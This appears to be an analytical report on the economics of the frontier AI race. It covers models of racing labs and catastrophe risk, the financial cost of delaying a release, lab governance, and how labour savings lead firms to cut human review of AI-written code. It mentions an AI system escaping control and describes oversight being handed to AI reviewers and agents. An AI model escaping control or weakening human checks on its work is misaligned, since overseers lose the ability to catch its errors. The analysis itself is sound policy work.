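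Giving every firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of doom in a market below the critical size, because firms can put resources into both speed and safety, but raises the risk in a larger market. The number of frontier labs isn't enough to tell which case applies, because nobody knows how large the prize or the danger is.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

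A racing lab can go too fast for two reasons. First, it is in a contest, so speeding up improves its odds of winning the prize. Second, its speed adds to a danger that threatens all the labs, but it counts only its own share of the harm (a hazard externality). Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much each contributes.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three labs during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing between serving customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, the lab chooses a constant share for capability research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

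A lab runs some risk every month it has a powerful system, and a further risk each time it moves to a stronger one that nobody yet understands. Both risks rise with capability and fall as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts both risks at every later stage by about 64%. A lab that goes slowly therefore knows more when it reaches each dangerous stage, but it also spends longer there. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge lowers the risk by more than the extra time raises it.

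A lab's payoff is

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first term is the chance that no catastrophe happens, where H is the total hazard from all the labs over the whole period. (An H of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.) The second term makes a later arrival worth less, where T is the lab's arrival date and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. In the last term, Π is the prize, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth whoever wins. An earlier arrival raises p. Gan calls the strength of that effect κ and sets it so that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, which compounds to 2.5 over a year.

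The lab then has to decide whether to take one more month. Let V be the amount by which that month lowers the total hazard. If all N labs slow down together, under a common rule, nobody's odds of winning change, and the month is worthwhile whenever V is at least r. A lab deciding for itself counts only V/N. It gives up r, as before, and also some of its chance of winning, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. So it takes the month only if

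V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

or, multiplying by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. A racing lab therefore rejects any month of delay that lowers the total hazard by less than 0.083, although the labs as a group would accept one that lowered it by 0.0025.

Gan switches the two forces off one at a time and then together:

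| What drives the labs | Hazard reduction needed for a month's delay | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (the race) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

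(The 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates. The other figures are Gan's own.)

The risk is 69 percentage points higher under the race than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. But removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for any given gain, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

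When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. So even within this model, whether the prize is the main problem depends on how dangerous a fast takeoff would be, which people disagree about.

Adding labs makes the race worse here too. Two labs would put 11% of their computing into capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would put in 95%, the most the model allows, with an 81% chance. If each extra lab brings its own danger, labs may do less research as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

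### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing into capability research, then calculated, rather than measured, how strongly a head start must be rewarded (κ) for that to be their best choice. The 69 months, the 6% and the split between causes follow from these inputs and are not forecasts.

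The exercise shows that if labs race this fast while each month of delay would cut the hazard by 8.3%, impatience and disregard for rivals' losses can't alone explain their speed. Together, these justify turning down a month of delay only if it is worth less than 0.75%. Gan attributes the rest to the contest to be first, but some of it could equally come from managers not believing the risk is so high. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, a month of delay would be worth only 0.63%, and they would go at least as fast with no prize for winning. Surveys of AI researchers cited by Gan give medians of 5% to 10%, although those are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed.

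The calculation stops working altogether in four situations:

- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Labs would already choose to go faster than Gan assumed, so there is nothing left for the contest to explain.
- The takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The danger is then packed into so little time that getting through it quickly becomes attractive in itself.
- Safety research is too slow to help much. Gan's baseline is that a year's pause for safety work cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, and the fit fails if the pause leaves it above about 49%.
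- More than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful systems at all, and not from the step to stronger ones. Going slowly then mostly prolongs the exposure.

Gan's way of fitting κ fails in these cases, because no value makes the assumed level of research the labs' best choice. With a nine-month takeoff, for example, a lab whose rivals put in 50% would do better by almost stopping or by doing as much research as it can. A takeoff that short is plausible, since the published forecasts Gan cites have medians of 9 to 18 months. If κ instead stays at its usual value, the labs still race in a nine-month takeoff. They do as much research as they can and finish in seven months, and removing the contest still closes 91% of the gap.

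The common rule is also less practical than it looks in the table. Spending 0.06% of computing on research is close to stopping, and it looks attractive partly because the labs' payoff leaves out what they earn from customers in the meantime. The payoff also leaves out benefits and losses to the public. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by a year at most, the labs would take 30 months and the risk would be 47%, which is much lower than 75% but still far above 6%.

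### How large is the prize for being first?

All these results hold only if the prize depends on arriving early, and they vary greatly with how much it does. If a head start were half as decisive as Gan assumes, the labs would put 8% of their computing into capability research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as decisive, they would put in 95% and the risk would be 81%.

Current leads look small and short-lived. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reports that in the first week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, with 60 points to 59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Two weeks later, Google was first on Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. *AI大模型周榜* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese weekly summary of that ranking, shows the models in seventh to tenth place within two points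 of each other. A new Google model entered in third place and pushed Meta's down to fourth.

Customers also move between AI companies. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that on 30 November, for the first time that year, people spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. This covers only one platform on one day, so it is stronger evidence of how easily buyers can switch than of which company is winning.

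A lab may gain even less from being first if everyone can soon download a cheaper model that is nearly as good. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two downloadable Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They ask whether AI models could become interchangeable commodities, which would be disastrous for the labs' margins.

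In Gan's model, the race would end if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the whole danger its research added, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish after a delay and leave out whatever they want to keep, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

None of this fully rules out the prize, partly because Gan's race doesn't need a decisive one. A lab three months ahead of two level rivals would have about a 38% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level. This small advantage is consistent with a market in which the lead keeps changing hands, and it still produces the race in the table because the prize is half of what the labs stand to gain.

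A lead of a few months could also matter more later. Progress speeds up during Gan's eighteen-month takeoff period, and half of it comes in the last three months. A lab following the same path three months behind would have made only half the progress when the leader finished. Recursive self-improvement makes this possible, and if it works as Gan assumes, today's rankings are a bad guide to what being first will be worth.

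Finally, labs race for the prize they expect, even if it never comes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that the industry's leaders openly describe the pursuit of AGI in existential terms. On the evidence so far, being first in a given quarter has brought a modest, temporary reward. The case for a large prize rests mostly on expectations about AI that does its own research.

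### Does safety cost speed?

Some safety work plainly slows a lab down. Testing takes weeks, and a chip running a safety experiment can't train a stronger model at the same time. But the labs in Gan's model start with 45% of their computing going to customers, so a lab could expand its safety research by serving fewer of them and keep its capability research intact. A lab short of money might find the lost revenue harder to accept than a slower schedule, although the formal models don't include this choice.

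Poor safety can also slow a lab down. Better monitoring might have spared OpenAI its two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in. When careless work causes such delays, the trade-off between care and speed is weaker. It remains for any check that slows every model but prevents an accident only once in many years, because the delay is certain and the lab may never see the benefit.

Safer technology makes speed less risky, so a racing lab may respond by going faster. In one of Gan's variations, safety research becomes 25% more productive. At the old speed, this would cut the risk from 75% to 63%, but the labs raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing, and the risk falls only to 66%. Increasing every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% has a similar result. The labs race harder and the risk falls to 53.6%, while the same safety share under a common rule would bring it to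 4.1%. Both changes reduce the risk in every case Gan reports, but the labs' extra speed offsets part of the benefit.

### Who bears the danger?

The assumption that everyone shares the danger fits the worst cases best. If an AI system escaped control and no one could stop it, its maker, its competitors and people who had never used it would all suffer. Most accidents so far have been smaller and easier to trace. The Hugging Face break-in did little harm to OpenAI's rivals, so a lab that expects this sort of accident has a private reason to be careful.

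A competitor's small accident may also harm a lab, for instance if the public stops trusting AI or a government restricts the whole industry. Shared dangers therefore include losses short of extinction that a lab can't avoid through its own caution.

For true catastrophes, Gan's hazard externality is, if anything, too small, because it includes harm to other labs but not to anyone else. Suppose three equal labs together have a stake of 1 in avoiding a catastrophe and the rest of the public has a stake of 9. Each lab then bears one thirtieth of the total loss, whereas in Gan's model it bears one third. The common rule serves the labs' combined interest, so it may still be too fast for the public. This isn't certain, because the public would also lose by waiting for AI's benefits.

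The size of the gap between labs matters little to the assumption that they share the risk. A lab six months behind can cause a catastrophe that also harms the lab ahead of it. But the gap does affect how many labs are dangerous at the same time. A front-runner with a long lead would be the only dangerous lab for a while and could slow down without anyone overtaking it. At present, several companies would probably become dangerous within the same year.

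### Why it need not be a prisoner's dilemma

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. It argues that the gains from racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler reason. Two players each choose to build a very powerful AI or to pause. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. A builder's AI causes doom with probability p. Otherwise the builder wins W and the other player loses. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Let W be 10, losing −10, and doom −90 for everybody. One player's expected payoffs are then:

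| Player's own choice | p = 5%, other pauses | p = 5%, other builds | p = 20%, other pauses | p = 20%, other builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −14 | 0 | −26 |
| Build | 5 | −4.5 | −10 | −18 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma, because building is better whatever the other player does. At 20%, each player does better by matching the other's choice, whether that is to build or to pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. Both building and both pausing are stable outcomes, but both players prefer that both pause.

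The change comes where building alone stops being worthwhile. Writing D for the size of the loss from doom, building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative once

p > W/(W + D)

With doom nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. It would be 50% if doom were only as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom were 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, although fear of losing is the reason people usually give for racing.

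*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for two companies that keep developing until they decide to stop. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. The paper quotes Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused. Their answers fit a stag hunt but did not commit them to pausing, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

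Tan (2026) reaches a very different result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan argues that a catastrophe shared by everyone has no deterrent effect, however large it is, because it lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whether that player waits or not. In the columns where the other player builds, for example, doom takes 18 points off both payoffs when p is 20%, so it can't affect the choice between them. Tan concludes that rational players will deploy AI even when they expect to lose by doing so.

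The two sides differ mainly over what the rival is doing. Tan assumes that the race is under way, that the rival will speed up regardless, and that coming second is worth almost nothing. The last assumption looks too strong, since several companies in the industry have multibillion-dollar sales. The cancellation also holds only if a second builder adds nothing to the danger. In Gan's model, every lab adds some, and greater danger makes each month of delay more valuable, so even a racing lab has a reason to slow down.

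Real labs may disagree about p, however. Suppose one lab thinks it is 5% and the other thinks it is 20%, with the payoffs in the table. The first will build whatever the second does. The second would gladly have paused, but it knows the first will build, and it expects to lose 26 by waiting and only 18 by building too.

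## What a delay costs a company

Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan recalls in an article on Anthropic's prospectus. The company concedes in the prospectus that its safeguards are "incomplete" and have failed in the past, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It seems odd that anyone who believes both would hurry to develop AI.

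Rivalry explains some of the hurry, but a manager deciding whether to hold a model back for another month also weighs the cost of the delay against only the part of the danger it would remove. If the chance of disaster is 20% and a month of extra testing lowers it to 19.9%, the firm gives up a month to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the month costs and how much the firm would lose in a disaster.

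### What the firm gives up

Customers keep paying for the old model while a new one is delayed, so the lab loses the extra sales the new model would have brought in, minus the cost of providing them. This lost margin can be a large part of the lost sales, because running a finished model costs little compared with what customers pay for it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving its customers.

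The lab also keeps paying for chips it has rented, even if they are idle. Some customers choose a rival's model during the delay and stay with it. Investors who expected the new model sooner may pay less for the company's shares, charge more for loans, or decline to invest at all.

These costs are easy to count twice. Suppose a delay loses a lab $700 million in sales that would have needed $300 million of computing. If the lab can avoid paying for the computing, it is $400 million worse off. If it can't, it is $700 million worse off, with $400 million in lost margin and $300 million in idle computing. A fall in the share price that only reflects those lost profits is not an extra loss unless the lab has to sell new shares at the lower price.

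### When waiting is worth the money

Let c be the cost of a delay, Δp the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of a disaster, and L what the firm would lose in that disaster. A firm that cares only about its own money waits only if

Δp × L > c

Suppose a month's delay costs a firm $1 billion, made up of $400 million in lost margin, $300 million in idle computing and $300 million in lost customers (all the numbers here are invented). The delay lowers the probability of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. If the disaster would cost the firm $500 billion, waiting saves it $500 million on average, which is half of what waiting costs, so the firm releases the model. The firm can't lose more than it owns, but society as a whole would lose $5 trillion in the same disaster, so the delay is worth $5 billion to society.

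Society's costs are different too. When a customer switches, the firm loses a profit that its rival gains, so the $300 million drops out (provided the rival's product is about as good and as safe). But people who would have used the new model have to do without it for a month. Suppose it would have been worth $800 million to them beyond what they paid:

| $ billions, all invented | Firm | Society |
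|---|---|---|
| Lost margin | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Idle computing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Customers lost to a rival | 0.3 | 0 |
| Benefit that users forgo | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total cost of a month's delay | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Expected disaster losses avoided | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Better choice | Release | Wait |

The firm would wait if a month's delay reduced risk by more than 0.2 points, while society would want it to wait for any reduction above 0.03 points. A firm can therefore calculate correctly, believe every warning it publishes and still release a model earlier than society would want.

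But releasing the model without waiting would be better for society as well if having it a month sooner were worth more than $4.3 billion to its users, perhaps because it helped find a treatment for a common disease.

The rule is hard to apply because nobody can measure Δp. One manager may honestly think a month of testing removes 0.3 points of risk while another thinks it removes 0.1, and those estimates would lead them to opposite decisions. Δp also depends on what rivals do. If customers leave for a rival's model that is just as dangerous, the firm gets a smaller reduction in risk for its $1 billion than it expected.

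### Computing bought years ahead

Filings show more about computing than about any of the other costs. The 10 November version of Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030, and $70.7 billion is due within twelve months of 30 September. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). At that rate, a full year's revenue would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due in those twelve months.

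Some of this money is more firmly committed than the rest. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion to three cloud companies, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google is due $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft the rest, although Anthropic can cancel any part that Microsoft fails to deliver. Roughly $213.8 billion of the overall total is less firm because it comes from agreements that Anthropic or a supplier may be able to end, or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem's investor newsletter *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026).

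Under a long contract, a firm must pay for computing even if a delay leaves it unused, so the delay has to reduce risk more to be worthwhile. If the firm in the example could return its unused computing, a month's delay would cost $700 million instead of $1 billion, and a risk reduction of 0.14 points would be enough to justify it, instead of 0.2.

Labs sign long contracts for computing because short-term computing costs more. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which cost much more than the same computing under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme. A lab that wanted to remain free to slow down would have to buy more computing at the higher price, and a rival with long contracts could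 undercut it.

Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that a company has to order computing years before it knows how much revenue the computing will bring. If it orders too little, he said, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He added that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. If Anthropic does plan this way, its contracts leave some room for a slower schedule.

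The short-term purchases also suggest that idle computing is a smaller worry at the moment than the commitments imply. Anthropic was short of computing in the third quarter. If it had stopped training a new model for a month, it could have used some of the freed chips to serve customers and rented fewer at the high price. It couldn't have used all of them this way, because the best arrangement of chips for training isn't always the best for serving customers. If it had halted all research, it could hardly have found other uses for all the freed computing at once. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of the year, or about $1.6 billion a month. The cost of idle chips would rise sharply if demand weakened, and a lab would then be least able to afford it.

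Anthropic's reserves would also cover a month's delay. Sean counts $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, about twice what the company owes over the following year.

OpenAI has less room to absorb a delay than Anthropic, although the public figures are less precise. Altman wrote on X in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, or three and a half times its annualised revenue of $50 billion in October 2026. Such totals can shrink, and in February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Because its revenue is flat and its losses are heavy, OpenAI depends more than Anthropic does on new money from investors or a successful new model.

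### Customers who can leave

Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more than its customers have promised it. Kahn reports that about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic's own obligations, as of the November filing, were more than 80 times as large. The company told investors it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them. It has also been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would make a delay less risky.

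Customers are free to leave, but neither lab has published a figure for how many would leave over a month's delay. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's third quarter, when, according to Mowshowitz, its models were weak compared with its rivals'. Revenue kept growing, but more slowly. It rose by 47%, or $5.4 billion, after rising by about 144%, or $6.8 billion, in the second quarter. Mowshowitz mentions other possible causes of the slowdown, including the season and customers' concerns about how one model retained their data, and very fast growth tends to slow down anyway.

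Rijo also reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were now spending roughly nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left. This suggests that Anthropic lost few important customers. It also means that losing one costs the firm more, because it loses the growth in that customer's spending as well.

These figures give a rough estimate of what a month's delay might cost. Growth of 47% in a quarter is about 13.6% a month. If Anthropic's growth had run a month behind, its revenue would have been about 12% lower, a loss of nearly $700 million a month until it caught up. That is a high estimate for the delay of a single model, because some of the growth came from customers finding new uses for models they already had. But it does make the hypothetical $1 billion plausible.

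### Prices that fall while a lab waits

The price of a given level of ability is falling fast, so a new model loses commercial value quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

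A 13-fold fall over a year is about 19% a month. If prices follow costs, a model that could bring in $100 million in its first month would bring in $81 million for the same amount of use a month later, and about half the original amount after three months. A lab that waits while its rivals carry on loses the month in which its model would have been worth most, and the delay doesn't add a month of sales at the end. If the whole industry waited, each lab would lose less, because much of the fall in price comes from competitors releasing cheaper models.

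Falling prices also give the lab reasons to wait. It can produce the same ability more cheaply later, though it saves less if it has already signed a contract for the computing. And if a lead loses half its value every three months, it is worth less than a lasting one, so the lab has less reason to take risks to get it. Epoch's figure is also for a fixed score, and customers who want the best model available may keep paying a high price for whichever one that is. How much the lab loses to falling prices during a month's delay therefore depends on how many customers need the best model rather than just a good one.

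### What investors have already paid for

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record. The base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. After the first day of trading, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, about 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Investors would not pay that much for the current business alone, so the price includes products that don't exist yet. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI face pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the world will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, about twelve times the two companies' combined annualised revenue. Much of the money will come from cloud companies and chip buyers, who will also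 want a return.

A disappointed investor can sell, but this costs the company money only if it needs to raise more. Suppose a lab plans to sell $20 billion of new shares and a month's delay lowers the price by 5%. It then has to issue shares that would have been worth $21.05 billion before the fall, so its existing owners lose about $1 billion. This would double the cost of delay in the worked example, and the firm would wait only if doing so reduced the risk by at least about 0.4 points. A lab that has just raised the money it needs can ignore the fall more easily. Going public may therefore have made Anthropic more willing to wait because it raised cash, but also less willing because its staff and investors can now watch the share price all day.

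A high valuation also gives a company more to lose. If a disaster would wipe out $1.75 trillion of market value, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1.75 billion to the owners. That is more than the $1 billion that a month's delay costs in the example, so a firm that valuable would wait. But a more valuable firm usually has larger sales, so delay costs it more, and some disasters would destroy only part of its value.

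It is hard to tell from share prices how investors regard caution. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic's legal form requires it to consider more than their interests. Any such discount didn't prevent a record sale, even though the prospectus disclosed a safety-related delay in training. The shares later fell below the offer price, as Thomas Terrats noted in Fortune, but by 4 December they had recovered to about 45% above it. The company's value rose by more than $650 billion from its low, enough to hide any effect of a month's delay.

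### What executives say it costs

Executives and staff usually describe the cost of delay without putting a number on it. Anthropic told investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company chose the training delay, which has already happened, but the effect on revenue is only a possibility it warned about. Lawyers put such warnings in a prospectus because shareholders can sue over omitted risks, so the warnings are good evidence that a cost is possible but poor evidence of its size.

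More than 1,200 staff at several labs have made a stronger claim. They signed a petition, described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, which acknowledges that no lab can afford to slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". They know the business better than outsiders do, and many own shares that might lose value in a slowdown, so they have little obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. But "can't afford" could mean anything from bankruptcy to a bad quarter. Going by the figures in its own filing, Anthropic could pay for a month's delay many times over. It is less clear whether it could afford a year of falling behind, and the petition's wording fits that case better.

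In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, by contrast, the communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Under the decision rule, this evidence is ambiguous. A chief executive who cared only about money would have gone ahead with the offering, and so would one who was very worried but thought that postponing it would hardly lower the risk. Telling them apart would require a case where delay clearly made people safer and clearly cost the company a lot.

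### What directors are free to do

The decision rule assumes a firm that counts only its own money, but the law does not require directors at Anthropic or OpenAI to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh other interests as well as stockholders' returns. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

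Delaware's statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and didn't choose something that no sensible person would approve. Anthropic's board could therefore defend holding back a model at a cost of $1 billion by pointing to the public danger, or defend releasing it by pointing to the benefits. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The people who would bear most of the $5 trillion loss in the example have no such right. The company must publish a periodic statement on how it has served them, but Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort instead of results.

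Anthropic has added a second protection, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. Under Anthropic's registration statement, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. Its main remedy for a reckless release would therefore be to replace the directors who approved it, probably after the release. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to work as a good governance body and not as an AI safety body.

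OpenAI's arrangement is more specific about safety. When the company restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. Under conditions published by Delaware's attorney general, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions, not stockholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. These rules are meant to keep the financial cost of a delay out of the decision. But the committee relies on the company for much of what it knows about a model, and the foundation started with a stake of about 26% in the business, so the money for its charitable work depends on OpenAI's growth.

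Neither structure has had a hard public test. Kolter testified that the OpenAI committee has formally requested delays twice, which shows that it uses its powers, but requesting a delay that loses a few days of sales is a much easier test than requesting one that loses a year of market leadership. Anthropic's clearest sacrifice came in its dispute with the Pentagon. As Nolan recounts, the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic accepted a real loss for a principle, but that principle limited what customers may do with a model and didn't require the company to build the next one more slowly.

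## How saving labour removes human checks

A company under pressure to keep up with rivals can try to shorten its human checks. Even without rivals, it has a reason to shorten them once AI does most of the work, because the people checking that work then account for most of the remaining time and wages.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 80 to do the work and 20 to check it. AI then makes the work ten times faster, cutting it to 8 hours, but a person still needs 20 hours to check it, so the job takes 28 hours. The whole job is only 3.6 times faster, and checking has gone from 20% of the time to 71%. If the firm halves the checking time, the job takes 18 hours, which is 5.6 times faster than the original.

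Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. If checking is a share c of the original job, AI makes the rest a times faster, and the firm makes checking k times faster, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − c)/a + c/k)

Suppose human checking takes 20% of the time a task needs. If the checking stays the same, AI can't raise output more than fivefold, however fast it does the rest. Before AI, halving the checking would have raised output by 11%. Once AI does the rest of the work ten times faster, the same cut raises output by 56%, which is more than the firm would gain from making the AI infinitely fast. A manager who never thought about the check before now has a good reason to call it the bottleneck.

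The cost of cutting it is harder to see. Suppose each job contains ten errors, whoever does it, and that a full check finds eight of them and a half-length check finds six:

| | Hours per job | Speed compared with before | Errors missed per job | Errors missed per 100 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AI, full check | 28 | 3.6 | 2 | 7 |
| AI, half the check | 18 | 5.6 | 4 | 22 |
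| AI, no check | 8 | 12.5 | 10 | 125 |

Even if the firm doesn't shorten the check, more errors get through because it produces more work. If it halves the check, output rises 5.6-fold and missed errors rise elevenfold. The firm sees the ten hours it saves on each job in the same week. The two extra errors may not surface for months, perhaps in another department or at a customer's office, and by then it is hard to tell whether a longer check would have found them. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere* cites a January 2026 study that found more repetition and more technical debt in code written by AI agents. Technical debt is the later work that hard-to-maintain code creates for programmers, and code can carry a lot of it and still pass every test.

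Halving the check saves the firm work overall if each extra missed error takes less than five hours to fix. A misplaced button may well take less than that, but a leaked customer database would take more.

A firm can also check only a sample of its work. If it does 1,000 jobs a month and closely checks 100, it does 90% less checking. A fault that affects one job in 20 has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of turning up in the sample. A fault that affects one job in 200 has only a 39% chance, although it spoils about five jobs a month. Sampling is therefore more likely to miss rare faults, which presumably include those that cause catastrophic accidents.

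### Code that nobody has time to read

Frontier labs were among the first companies to reach this bottleneck, because their own models write software well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May. The share was in the low single digits in early 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also put his company's share at about 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026).

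The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since a line count doesn't measure quality. But reviewers have to read every line, whatever its quality. Even if engineers had raised the share of their time spent on review from 20% to 80%, each line would get half as much review time as before. The company acknowledges that human code review "has become a new bottleneck".

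Anthropic has responded by automating part of its code review. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is merged. When Anthropic tested the tool on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the tool clearly adds to human review, but it would have missed the other two thirds.

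*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI, first three engineers and later seven, built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. The company's coding agent, Codex, wrote about a million lines. The team estimates that this took about a tenth of the time it would have needed otherwise. If an engineer can review 200 lines an hour, reading all the code would take 5,000 hours, while three engineers working full time for five months have about 2,600 hours in total.

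People's capacity to test and check became the team's bottleneck. The team gave the agents tools to test the product themselves and moved almost all review to other agents. People may review a change but don't have to. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they handed most of that work to agents as well. Lopopolo's reasoning is that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive."

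This example matches the arithmetic's prediction almost exactly. Lopopolo thinks the approach was a good idea, and it may have been, because the product was a test version with a few hundred users inside the company, where errors were probably easy to correct. Lopopolo also cautions that the method depends on heavy investment in this particular codebase, and that nobody knows how coherent such a system stays over years. The danger is that a practice suited to an internal tool spreads to systems where errors are hard to correct, such as the software that monitors a model in training.

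### Research with fewer people in it

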